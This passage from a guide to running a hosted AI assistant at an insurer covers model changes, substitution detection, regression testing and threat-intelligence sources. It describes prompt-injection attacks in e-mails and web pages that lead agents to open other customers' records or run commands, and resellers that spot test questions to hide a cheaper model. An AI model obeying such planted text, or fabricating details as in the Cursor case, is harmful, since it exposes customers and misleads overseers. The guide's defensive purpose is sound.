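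Faults that expose one user's data to another, such as a broken cache, are hard to confirm because a model can invent details that look just as real. In *Cross-session content leakage*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported seeing file paths that seemed to belong to someone else. Cursor traced the request and replied that no other session was involved. The model had made up the paths, and every attempt to open one had failed.

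Reviewers can also dismiss a report of a real fault. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes how ChatGPT, during ordinary use, gave him what looked like another person's medical records. The first reviewer closed his report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, found a fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions", fixed it and paid him $2,000. Uzonyi's summary says the company confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but his more detailed account says it did not confirm this. His report is therefore good evidence of a fault, but not that a real patient's records were exposed.

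In a third, unresolved case, users of Anthropic's models reported on 5 June 2026 that they had received answers that seemed to belong to other customers. Anthropic's status page recorded only "elevated errors". The monitoring software vendor cside says the reports are consistent with a leak, but a leak has not been confirmed.

In all three cases, only the provider had the logs needed to settle the question. A deployer can help the provider trace a strange answer by recording the time and identifier of each request. It can do much less about leaks of its own data, because these would appear on a stranger's screen and the deployer may be the last to hear of them.

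### Subcontractors

Providers pass some customer data to other companies, for example to measure how people use a website. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) says that the intrusion began with a fraudulent text message and that Mixpanel detected it on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives the date as 9 November and says that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day, more than two weeks after Mixpanel discovered it.

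The data could include names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected. It first named only developers, then issued a correction in December that added a limited number of ChatGPT users. It said it had notified everyone at the same time. A deployer that had dismissed the first announcement because it used only ChatGPT would have needed to reconsider.

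Such a breach would not expose the insurer's letters to customers, but criminals would learn which employees manage its AI account. OpenAI warned that attackers could use these details to write convincing fraudulent messages. The approval record should therefore list which subcontractors receive account and usage data, as well as where prompts and answers go. A deployer normally learns of a breach from the provider, but it can get an early warning by registering the account with an e-mail address that it uses nowhere else. A fraudulent message to that address suggests that the provider or one of its suppliers has lost data.

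## Which changes by a model provider matter, and how are they detected?

A model provider can remove the basis for an approval without a leak or attack. The insurer approved its assistant after testing one version of a model under one set of terms, and the provider can change both. The provider announces some changes months ahead but makes others without notice, occasionally without realizing it. The insurer can detect these unannounced changes only through its own tests and its users' complaints.

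| Change | Usual notice | Possible effect on the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A new model behind the same name | A few weeks, sometimes none | The test results describe a model no longer in service |
| Retirement of a pinned version | Two weeks to six months | Requests fail, or go to a model the insurer has not tested |
| Altered filters or serving infrastructure | Usually none | The assistant refuses ordinary claims letters or makes more mistakes |
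| A feature switched on by default | Days or weeks, often only in release notes | The assistant gains an action or a data source that nobody approved |
| New data terms or subcontractors | Whatever the contract or the law requires | Customer data goes to a company missing from the approval record |
| Loss of the supplier | None to several months | The assistant stops, or must stop for some work |

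*Filters* are programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. The *serving infrastructure* is the hardware and software that runs the model. A provider can change either without changing the model or its name.

Someone has to read the provider's notices to learn of new data terms or a new subcontractor, because testing the assistant's answers won't reveal them. EU data protection law gives a client the chance to object before a company that processes personal data for it adds a subcontractor, but the notice may be a line on a web page that nobody at the insurer follows. New defaults also appear first in notices, though an administrator can confirm them in the settings. A default can determine which model is used. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, a new model became the default for Google's ready-made Antigravity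 agent on 12 November 2026. That presumably changed the model for anyone who had left the choice to Google.

### Names, versions and retirement dates

Software reaches a model through an *API*, an interface that lets one program call another, and each request names a model. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different model. Google moves its "latest" names to each new release after two weeks' notice by e-mail. It advises that most applications in real use name a specific stable model instead, and says stable models "usually don't change".

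Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it listed the model as *deprecated*, meaning due to be phased out, and reported in the same entry that requests for it were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer that had followed the advice on naming therefore had a different model behind the same name after eight weeks. Google may have e-mailed customers earlier, but its release notes contain no earlier warning.

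Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted much longer but ended in a similar way. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available "until further notice". Google gave that notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot, and from 1 December it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged that model's prices. Google warned that some requests would need rewriting because the newer model does not accept certain settings.

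Other services reject the request. On Google's separate cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returned an error in May 2026, according to Google Cloud. An error might stop the insurer's assistant for a morning, but the insurer would notice. Rerouting keeps the assistant working, so the insurer may not notice that its test results are for a different model. Before relying on a pinned version, a deployer should find out whether the service will return an error or reroute requests once that version is retired.

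The three largest American providers differ widely in the notice they give:

| Provider | Ordinary models | Preview and specialised models | After the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | 3 months for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Same, for any publicly released model | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | From none to over 3 months in 2026 | At least 2 weeks for previews | Some requests go to another model |

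These notice periods come from the companies' own pages and are weaker than contractual guarantees. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its minimum for generally available models is six months. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum contains a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice". Google ended Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days after announcing the date in its release notes, less than the two weeks' notice set out in its naming rules. Anthropic has kept close to its minimum, and its *Model deprecations* page shows 61 days between notice and retirement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The page also lists the earliest date each current model could be retired, which helps a deployer plan its next round of tests.

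One model can have several end dates. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the change, but left its API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on 9 March, according to the tracking page *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. OpenAI's own API will serve the model until 14 January 2027. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude also follow their own schedules. The approval record should therefore name the service as well as the model.

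Because the insurer bought the assistant from a vendor, the model provider e-mails retirement notices to the vendor, and the insurer receives them only if the vendor passes them on. The insurer can require this in its contract with the vendor. OpenAI's API also reports a model's shutdown date once one exists, and a short program can check that field every day.

### Behaviour that changed under a stable name

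The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. GPT-3.5, the cheaper model, improved at the prime-number task over the same months.

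Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that many readers had taken this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test counted such code as broken even when the code itself was correct. In the first version of the prime-number test, every number was prime, so a model that had only switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" appeared to have become much less capable. The objection is sound as a point about ability, but if a deployer's software passed the code straight to another program, it would have stopped working whether or not the model had become less capable.

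Both versions in that comparison had dated names, so a customer could stay on the March version for a while. ChatGPT users had no such choice in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter people and endorse doubtful ideas. The update finished rolling out on 25 April, and OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and the company released the update.

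Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the infrastructure that serves its models. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third interfered with the choice of the next word. Nobody had changed the models, so pinning a version gave no protection. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

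These cases show that a provider's testing can miss a change that matters, even when the provider is looking for one. A small weekly test would be unlikely to catch a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, but an employee who reads a hundred drafts a day might see it every day. Staff complaints are therefore evidence of such faults, and the insurer needs somewhere to collect them.

### Detecting a different model from outside

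A customer who sees only a model's answers can sometimes tell that the model has changed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from an API and from a trusted copy of the same model, then measured how much the two sets differed. With about ten answers to each prompt, their test detected a typical distortion about 77% of the time. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run for comparison, and found that the answers from 11 services differed detectably from those of the published models.

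A service may have compressed the model to save money or set it up differently, so such a difference does not prove bad faith, or even that the answers are worse. The method requires a trusted copy of the model, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6. For a closed model, a deployer can still save answers from the day of approval and compare later answers with them.

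Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, considered a provider that tries to hide its use of a cheaper model. It might send only some requests to that model, or recognise test questions and answer them with the advertised one. Tests based on text alone did poorly against these tactics and at detecting a slightly compressed model. *Log probabilities*, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, gave stronger evidence, but many APIs do not supply them.

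If an API returns log probabilities, customers can use them to detect small changes to the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) observes that providers sell access to fixed model versions, but customers have "no practical way to verify this consistency". Its method repeatedly records the log probabilities and allows for their natural variation between identical requests. It detected changes as small as one extra training step, at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods.

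Two newer methods work on text alone and concern resellers, which have a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 live services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller a meaningful amount of money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of an unchanged model. Sixteen checks are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method with a true rate of 17% would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses resellers that substitute another model for only a fraction of answers. It distinguishes substitution from the changes honest providers make, such as adding default instructions or adjusting how the next word is chosen. Those changes shift the whole batch of answers, while substitution leaves individual answers that look out of place for the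 advertised model.

For an organisation that buys directly from a large provider, deliberate substitution of the model is probably a smaller risk than an update or a fault. An identity test can show the insurer that the model has changed, but not whether replies to customers have become worse or injected instructions have become more likely to succeed.

### The deployer's own test set

The deployer can answer that question with a *regression test*, a fixed set of inputs with known acceptable results, run on a schedule and again before moving to a new model. The insurer's set, which uses only invented customers, might contain ordinary questions about cover, requests the assistant should refuse, and e-mails with planted instructions to open another customer's record. The test should go through the whole deployment, including the search tool and the filters, since a fault in any of them can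 change the result. For the planted instructions, the log of tool requests is a better measure than the wording of the reply because it shows whether the assistant asked for the other record.

Suppose that planted instructions succeed in 4 of 200 tests before an update and in 14 of 200 after it, a rise from 2% to 7%. Chance alone could produce some difference. If the two runs were independent samples, the usual test would divide the difference by its expected variation:

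z = (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>) ]

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.02, *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.07, both *n* are 200, and *p* is the combined rate for the two runs, 18 in 400 or 0.045. This gives z = 0.05 / 0.0207, or about 2.4. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02). An exact calculation, which is more suitable for such small counts, gives about 3%. The insurer therefore has fairly good evidence that the update made the assistant easier to manipulate.

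But the runs are not independent samples, because the insurer used the same 200 e-mails both times. Some of those e-mails are harder to resist than others, and that difficulty is present in both runs. A paired analysis removes it by looking only at the e-mails whose result changed. If the update had no effect, each of those would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The evidence then depends on something the totals conceal, namely how many of the four attacks that worked before still work:

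| Earlier successes that still succeed | Newly successful | No longer successful | p (exact paired test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 0.03 |

In the top row, the results for ten e-mails changed, all for the worse. If a change in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about twice in a thousand trials. The insurer must keep the result for each e-mail, because it cannot do this analysis later from weekly totals alone.

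A language model can produce different results for the same e-mail on the same day, which makes it harder to compare results before and after a change. Developers used to reduce this variation with a setting called *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic's newest API version rejects the setting, and Google has deprecated it. The remaining remedy is to run each e-mail several times before and after the change and compare its success rates. Because runs of the same e-mail tend to give the same result, five runs of 200 e-mails provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests.

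Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the insurer tests every week and reacts whenever p falls below 0.05, an assistant that never changes will still set off the alarm in about 5% of weeks, or about 2.6 times a year. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Staff who investigate three alarms and find nothing may not look closely at the fourth. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce the expected number to one in about 19 years, but it would also miss more real changes. It is better to repeat the test immediately after an alarm and investigate only if the second run agrees. The baseline should also combine several runs, because a single lucky run on approval day would make every later week look worse.

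Small test sets also miss changes. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the insurer would miss a doubling from 2% to 4% nearly four times out of five with 200 tests in each run, and would need about 1,100 to catch it 80% of the time. A year of weekly results that show no change is therefore weak evidence that the rate has not moved by a percentage point or two. A fixed test set also measures only whether the assistant's handling of known attacks has changed, so the insurer has to add new attacks as researchers publish them and compare runs only on the e-mails they share.

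The notice period before a migration gives the insurer time to run the old and new models side by side. OpenAI advises customers to do this with representative requests and to compare cost and speed as well as the answers. The insurer needs to make the comparison before the old version is withdrawn, because afterwards only saved results remain. If the provider reroutes requests, a test under the old name will then run on the new model, and the insurer may not notice. The insurer should also keep its tests and results outside the provider's systems, because the provider may discontinue those too. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its evaluation tool on 30 November and directed customers to other software.

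### When a provider becomes unavailable

Testing helps when a model changes, but a deployer can also lose the model altogether for reasons unrelated to its quality. This happened to some users of Claude in 2026. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Three days later it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

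The department relied on two separate laws, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, and courts have reached opposite results on them. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the department and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped tasks government users requested, and that the department could not be sure the model would perform as needed. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani,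 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued from the court's record since 2018 that a rehearing was likely. A defence contractor has to plan for either outcome.

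Contractors were affected well before the appeals court ruled. By July, government offices and larger contractors were asking them to find and remove Claude and certify that they no longer used it. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) warned that different offices, sometimes within one agency, were sending materially different demands. To answer any of them, a company needed to know where it used Claude, including inside other vendors' products. An inventory that listed only "e-mail assistant", without naming the model behind it, would have been little help.

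The scope was also uncertain. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, government lawyers in the California case told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department. Those assurances concerned the designation that the California judge later found unlawful. They may not apply to the designation still in force, which rests on the other law. The insurer had no defence contracts, so it could have continued as before.

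A second event in 2026 affected every customer. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security, and that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers. Fable 5 had been released only a few days earlier. A deployer that had already moved to either model would have had to replace it at once, because Anthropic's 60 days' notice gave no protection against a government order. By December Anthropic again listed both models as active.

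The insurer can prepare for a switch by choosing a second model, preferably from another provider, and running the same regression tests on it in advance. This takes some money and staff time. Without this preparation, the insurer would have to either stop the assistant or send customers' letters through a model it has never tested.

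## Where do organisations learn about new threats?

The insurer's test set contains only attacks that the insurer already knows about. It has to learn about new ones from outside sources, which differ in how soon they report an attack and what they leave out.

### Supplier advisories

An advisory is a supplier's notice of a flaw in its product, usually with the affected versions and the remedy. Suppliers generally wait to publish one until a fix is ready, because an earlier notice would help attackers. Customers can therefore be exposed for months without knowing it. For example, Microsoft fixed CoSnitch about eight months after Varonis reported it. Advisories also cover only what the supplier regards as a flaw, so they leave out policy changes such as GitHub's new default for Copilot models.

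When a deployer runs the software itself, the supplier has to announce an update or nobody will install it. A hosted assistant runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can fix a flaw for every customer at once, which is quicker than waiting for thousands of administrators to install an update. But the customer has nothing to install and no version number to check, and the vendor has much less reason to tell anyone about the flaw. SearchLeak received a CVE even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, but a vendor could fix such a flaw without disclosing it.

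Customers still need to know about flaws the vendor has fixed, because attackers may have stolen data before the fix. The insurer would want to know how long the flaw was exploitable, what the assistant could reach during that time, and whether misuse would appear in any log. It can ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to report security flaws in the hosted service, including those already fixed.

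### CVE records

A CVE number lets people recognise that an advisory, a news report and a scanner's alert describe the same flaw. An authorised organisation, often the product's maker, writes the record for each number. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an index page for one type of weakness, includes a record that GitLab published on 13 October 2026 about a flaw in its software development platform. Someone with an account could insert text into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands in another user's name. The record gives the affected versions, the fixed versions and a severity score of 7.3 out of 10. A day later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added an assessment, which listed no exploitation.

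A CVE record can also cite a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the types of mistake that cause flaws. CWE-1427 covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that stops the model distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. Only 19 records cited it by mid-October 2026, which is very few for a weakness that affects almost any product in which a model reads outside text. A deployer therefore can't rely on the class to find every case.

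A search for "prompt injection" would miss some of the 19 records, such as one about MoviePilot, an open-source program for managing films. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page that make the model run commands on the user's computer. The record's title uses the term "Command Injection", which refers to the result of the attack.

Records can also be late or contain errors. Context7 supplies programming documentation to AI coding agents. The record of a flaw in it dates from 18 August 2026, although the flaw had been public since 5 March. The record also misspells the maker's name, Upstash, as "Uptash", so software that matches flaws to products by vendor name could miss the flaw.

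### The US National Vulnerability Database

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records. NIST previously aimed to add details to every record, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Many security tools rely on those details to identify which flaws are relevant to their users.

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyse only the CVEs that meet its priorities, because submissions had grown faster than it could process them. Flaws that attackers are known to have exploited have always had priority. NIST still lists CVEs that don't meet its priorities, but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved its backlog of CVEs published before 1 March into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the submitting organisation has supplied one. Anyone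 can e-mail NIST to ask it to analyse a particular CVE, which it will do as resources allow.

"Lowest priority" refers to NIST's queue. NIST acknowledges that such flaws may have a significant impact on the systems they affect.

The announcement doesn't mention AI, but the change probably affects a lot of AI software, because NIST is concentrating on flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact and a new connector or agent toolkit may have few users. That connector could still be the insurer's most sensitive component if it links the model to the policy records. A scanner that depends on NIST's product lists may not report a flaw in the connector, so the insurer should also search the original CVE records for the names of the products it uses.

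A flaw's only severity score may now come from the product's maker, which knows the product well but has a reason to prefer a low score. The score also depends on which version of the standard scoring system is used. Amazon gave a flaw in its toolkit for AI agents 9.2 (critical) under the newer version and 8.1 (high) under the older one, so an alert limited to critical flaws would miss it if it relied on the older version.

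### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. If an entry matches a product in the insurer's inventory, someone should look at it the same day.

These conditions keep the catalogue reliable but exclude much of what threatens a generative AI deployment. It cannot list a flaw in a hosted service if the flaw has no CVE, or a general weakness in language models that has no clear remedy. It also leaves out flaws that attackers are exploiting unnoticed. A deployer who followed only this catalogue would probably not have heard of any of the Copilot and Rovo flaws, since nobody has reported real attacks using them.

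### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation that runs the CVE programme, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS lists *tactics*, which are an attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access or getting data out, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving them. Its case studies show how attackers or researchers combined techniques against particular systems.

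In September 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an authorised mock attack, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The labels roughly match the usual stages of *exploit maturity*, which describes whether an attack is theoretical, has been demonstrated in working form, or has been used against real victims. "Feasible" is somewhat stronger than theoretical, because somebody has made the technique work.

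A label applies to a technique in general, so "Realized" doesn't mean that anyone has attacked the insurer's product. A technique and one of its forms can also have different labels. In the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), acquiring a target's public AI material is labelled Realized, but collecting datasets, which is one form of it, is labelled only Demonstrated.

The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November, citing MITRE's change log. MITRE's May 2026 release has 101 (MITRE, 2026), a rise of a fifth in six months. EC-Council's higher figure of 170 probably includes sub-techniques. Part of the growth comes from better cataloguing, so the count does not measure how fast the threat itself is growing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter,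 2026) describes a project in which banks, technology companies and others helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun issuing rapid reports on major incidents, but a deployer will rarely hear of a flaw in a particular product there first. ATLAS is more useful for deciding what to ask about a deployment. MITRE added agent memory poisoning in September 2025, months before Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft. A deployer who had responded by checking which of its assistants kept long-term memories would have known where to look when the flaw became public. Deployers also learn something when a technique's label changes from Demonstrated to Realized, even though the technique is the same.

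### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks. It published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) compares the ranking with the previous edition:

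| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 |
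| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough to act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions or other text meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index used to retrieve documents is flawed | 8 |
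| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software acts on the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Earlier editions rested on practitioners' judgement alone. ReversingLabs reports that for this edition the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgement.

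With those weights, a risk can rank high even if it has caused almost no incidents. Suppose, as a simplification, that the vote and the incident data each produce a score from 0 to 1. A risk with a vote score of 1 and an incident score of 0 gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 overall. A risk with an incident score of 1 would rank above it only if its vote score was more than two-thirds.

Prompt injection ranked first, although it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Misinformation had the opposite pattern, with few votes and many incidents, and rose two places.

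Another possible explanation is that practitioners overrate prompt injection. Some of them sell protection against it, and security companies are among the sponsors of the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which produces the list. The low count is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show which is right. A high count would also have supported ranking prompt injection first, so OWASP's explanation is hard to refute with these data.

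Organisations' defences alone seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between the vote and the incident record for prompt injection. Organisations also work hard to prevent sensitive information disclosure, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two match closely for that risk.

How incidents are recorded may explain more of it. An entry in a vulnerability database records a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Flaws in hosted services may never get an entry. A classifier could categorise a case like MoviePilot by its result, and victims may not notice that their data was stolen through an injected e-mail. Each of these would lower the count however good the defences were.

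The Copilot and Rovo cases have no known victims, which is the best evidence that the threat is overrated. The researchers' demonstrations show that the weakness is real, but not how often criminals exploit it. Injection's first-place ranking is best understood as practitioners' judgement of how much harm it could do.

Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones would help decide between the explanations. If defence keeps the number of incidents low, deployers' logs should contain many blocked injections.

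The ranking is also a weak guide to the risks of any one deployment. Prompt injection deserves first place for an assistant that reads strangers' e-mail, but misinformation may be the larger concern for a tool that only summarises internal manuals. A lower rank does not mean a smaller risk. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last even though OWASP widened it to include software that automatically fetches addresses in a model's answer. SearchLeak used this automatic fetching to get data out, and a deployer who prepared only for the top five risks could overlook it.

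OWASP has a separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, and the insurer needs both lists because its assistant can use tools. Neither is meant as an alert service. OWASP also publishes round-ups of recent attacks, but these lag as well. According to Claw Times (2026), one from 14 April covered eight incidents since the start of January.

### Incident databases and researchers' disclosures

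Incident databases collect public reports of things that have gone wrong. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* indexes more than 7,000 entries that readers can filter, and links each to the OWASP lists and ATLAS. Before approving a new connector, the insurer could search such an index for the product's name and for failures of similar products.

The totals are less useful. Databases contain only what someone has disclosed, and well-known products attract more attention from researchers and journalists. Nobody knows how many deployments ran without trouble over the same period, so organisations cannot use the number of incidents to estimate how likely one is. An empty search result for a little-known product probably means only that nobody has looked at it closely.

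Researchers' reports usually contain the most detail. They describe how the data moved, so a deployer can work out whether the same route exists in a different product. SearchLeak, for example, gave every deployer a reason to check whether its own assistant displays images from the web. Researchers normally tell the vendor first and publish after the fix, so customers wait as long as they would for an advisory. Sometimes they publish without one, as PromptArmor did with the second Rovo flaw, and their report may then be the customer's only warning. Researchers at security companies have a reason to choose popular products and emphasise the worst case.

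### The deployer's own logs and tests

Only the deployer's own records show what is happening in its deployment, because the sources above cover products or methods in general. At the insurer, these records include tool requests that the software blocked, regression test results and staff complaints. When the software blocks a request for another customer's policy record, the insurer has a finding that day, months before it could appear in any public database.

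Logs are useful only if the system records the right events and someone examines them. A hosted product may not give customers a record of what the model retrieved or which addresses it opened. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor before approval which events it logs, how long it keeps the logs and whether customers can export them.

No small organisation can follow every source every day. The insurer could divide the work like this:

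| Source | When to check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier advisories and release notes | As they arrive | Any product in the inventory |
| CVE records | Daily, by an automatic search | Product names, alternative spellings and CWE-1427 |
| Catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities | Daily, by an automatic search | Any match |
| Researchers' disclosures | Weekly | Attacks on products with similar data and tools |
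| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly | New techniques and changed maturity labels |
| OWASP lists | When a new edition appears | Risks that the approval record and tests leave out |
| Incident databases | Before each approval or review | Failures of the same product or type of product |
| Own logs, tests and complaints | Continuously | Blocked requests and changes in behaviour |

The same flaw may be reported by four of these sources within a week. Whoever records findings should merge the duplicates, using the CVE number where there is one. A flaw in a hosted service may have no CVE number, only a name the researchers gave it.

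### Matching a finding to deployments

For matching to work, each inventory entry needs at least the model, its version, the vendor, the data, the tools and an owner who can answer questions about the system. Suppose the insurer has three entries:

| Field | E-mail assistant | Coding agent | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A small software company | GitLab | Microsoft |
| Model and version | A pinned version from a model provider | Set by the insurer's administrator | Set by Microsoft |
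| Product version | Hosted, none visible | 19.3.2, on the insurer's servers | Hosted, none visible |
| Data | Customer e-mails and policy records | Program code | Staff e-mail and files |
| Tools | Search records, save drafts, send replies | Edit code, run commands | Search, write files, run code |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of software | IT manager |

GitLab's October flaw affects versions from 19.3 up to but not including 19.3.5, so it matches the coding agent by version number. ReLeak matches the office assistant by vendor and product, because there is no version to compare. If a researcher publishes a new way of hiding instructions in e-mail, the match depends on the data field. It would match both the e-mail assistant and the office assistant, whichever vendor made them, because both read messages from outside. An inventory that listed only product names would miss this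 match.

A hypothetical organisation has 40 use cases, each with its own deployment, and records 25 findings in a month. Checking every finding against every use case would mean assessing 25 × 40 = 1,000 pairs, which would take about 333 hours at 20 minutes per pair. If each finding matches two deployments on average, assessing only the matches would reduce this to 25 × 2 = 50 pairs and about 17 hours.

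Findings can vary widely around this average. A finding about a model that all 40 use cases share would account for 40 of the 50 pairs, leaving ten for the other 24 findings. In such a month, the assessor might deal with the shared model first and then look only at what differs between deployments.

The saving also depends on an accurate inventory. If one entry in ten lacks the details needed for matching, and the findings are spread evenly, the organisation will miss about five of the 50 pairs each month without knowing it. When an entry is unclear, it is safer to treat the finding as a match and ask the owner, because a false match wastes only 20 minutes, while a missed one can leave a known weakness open for months.

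A new tool or feature can make an old finding relevant, so the insurer should also keep findings that had no match and check them against each inventory entry it adds or changes.

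## How severe is a finding for one particular deployment?

The insurer's e-mail assistant and its office assistant can match the same finding, but the insurer has to judge severity separately for each because the two assistants hold different data and can do different things with it. Assessors usually start from a published score, which for most software flaws comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

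### What CVSS measures

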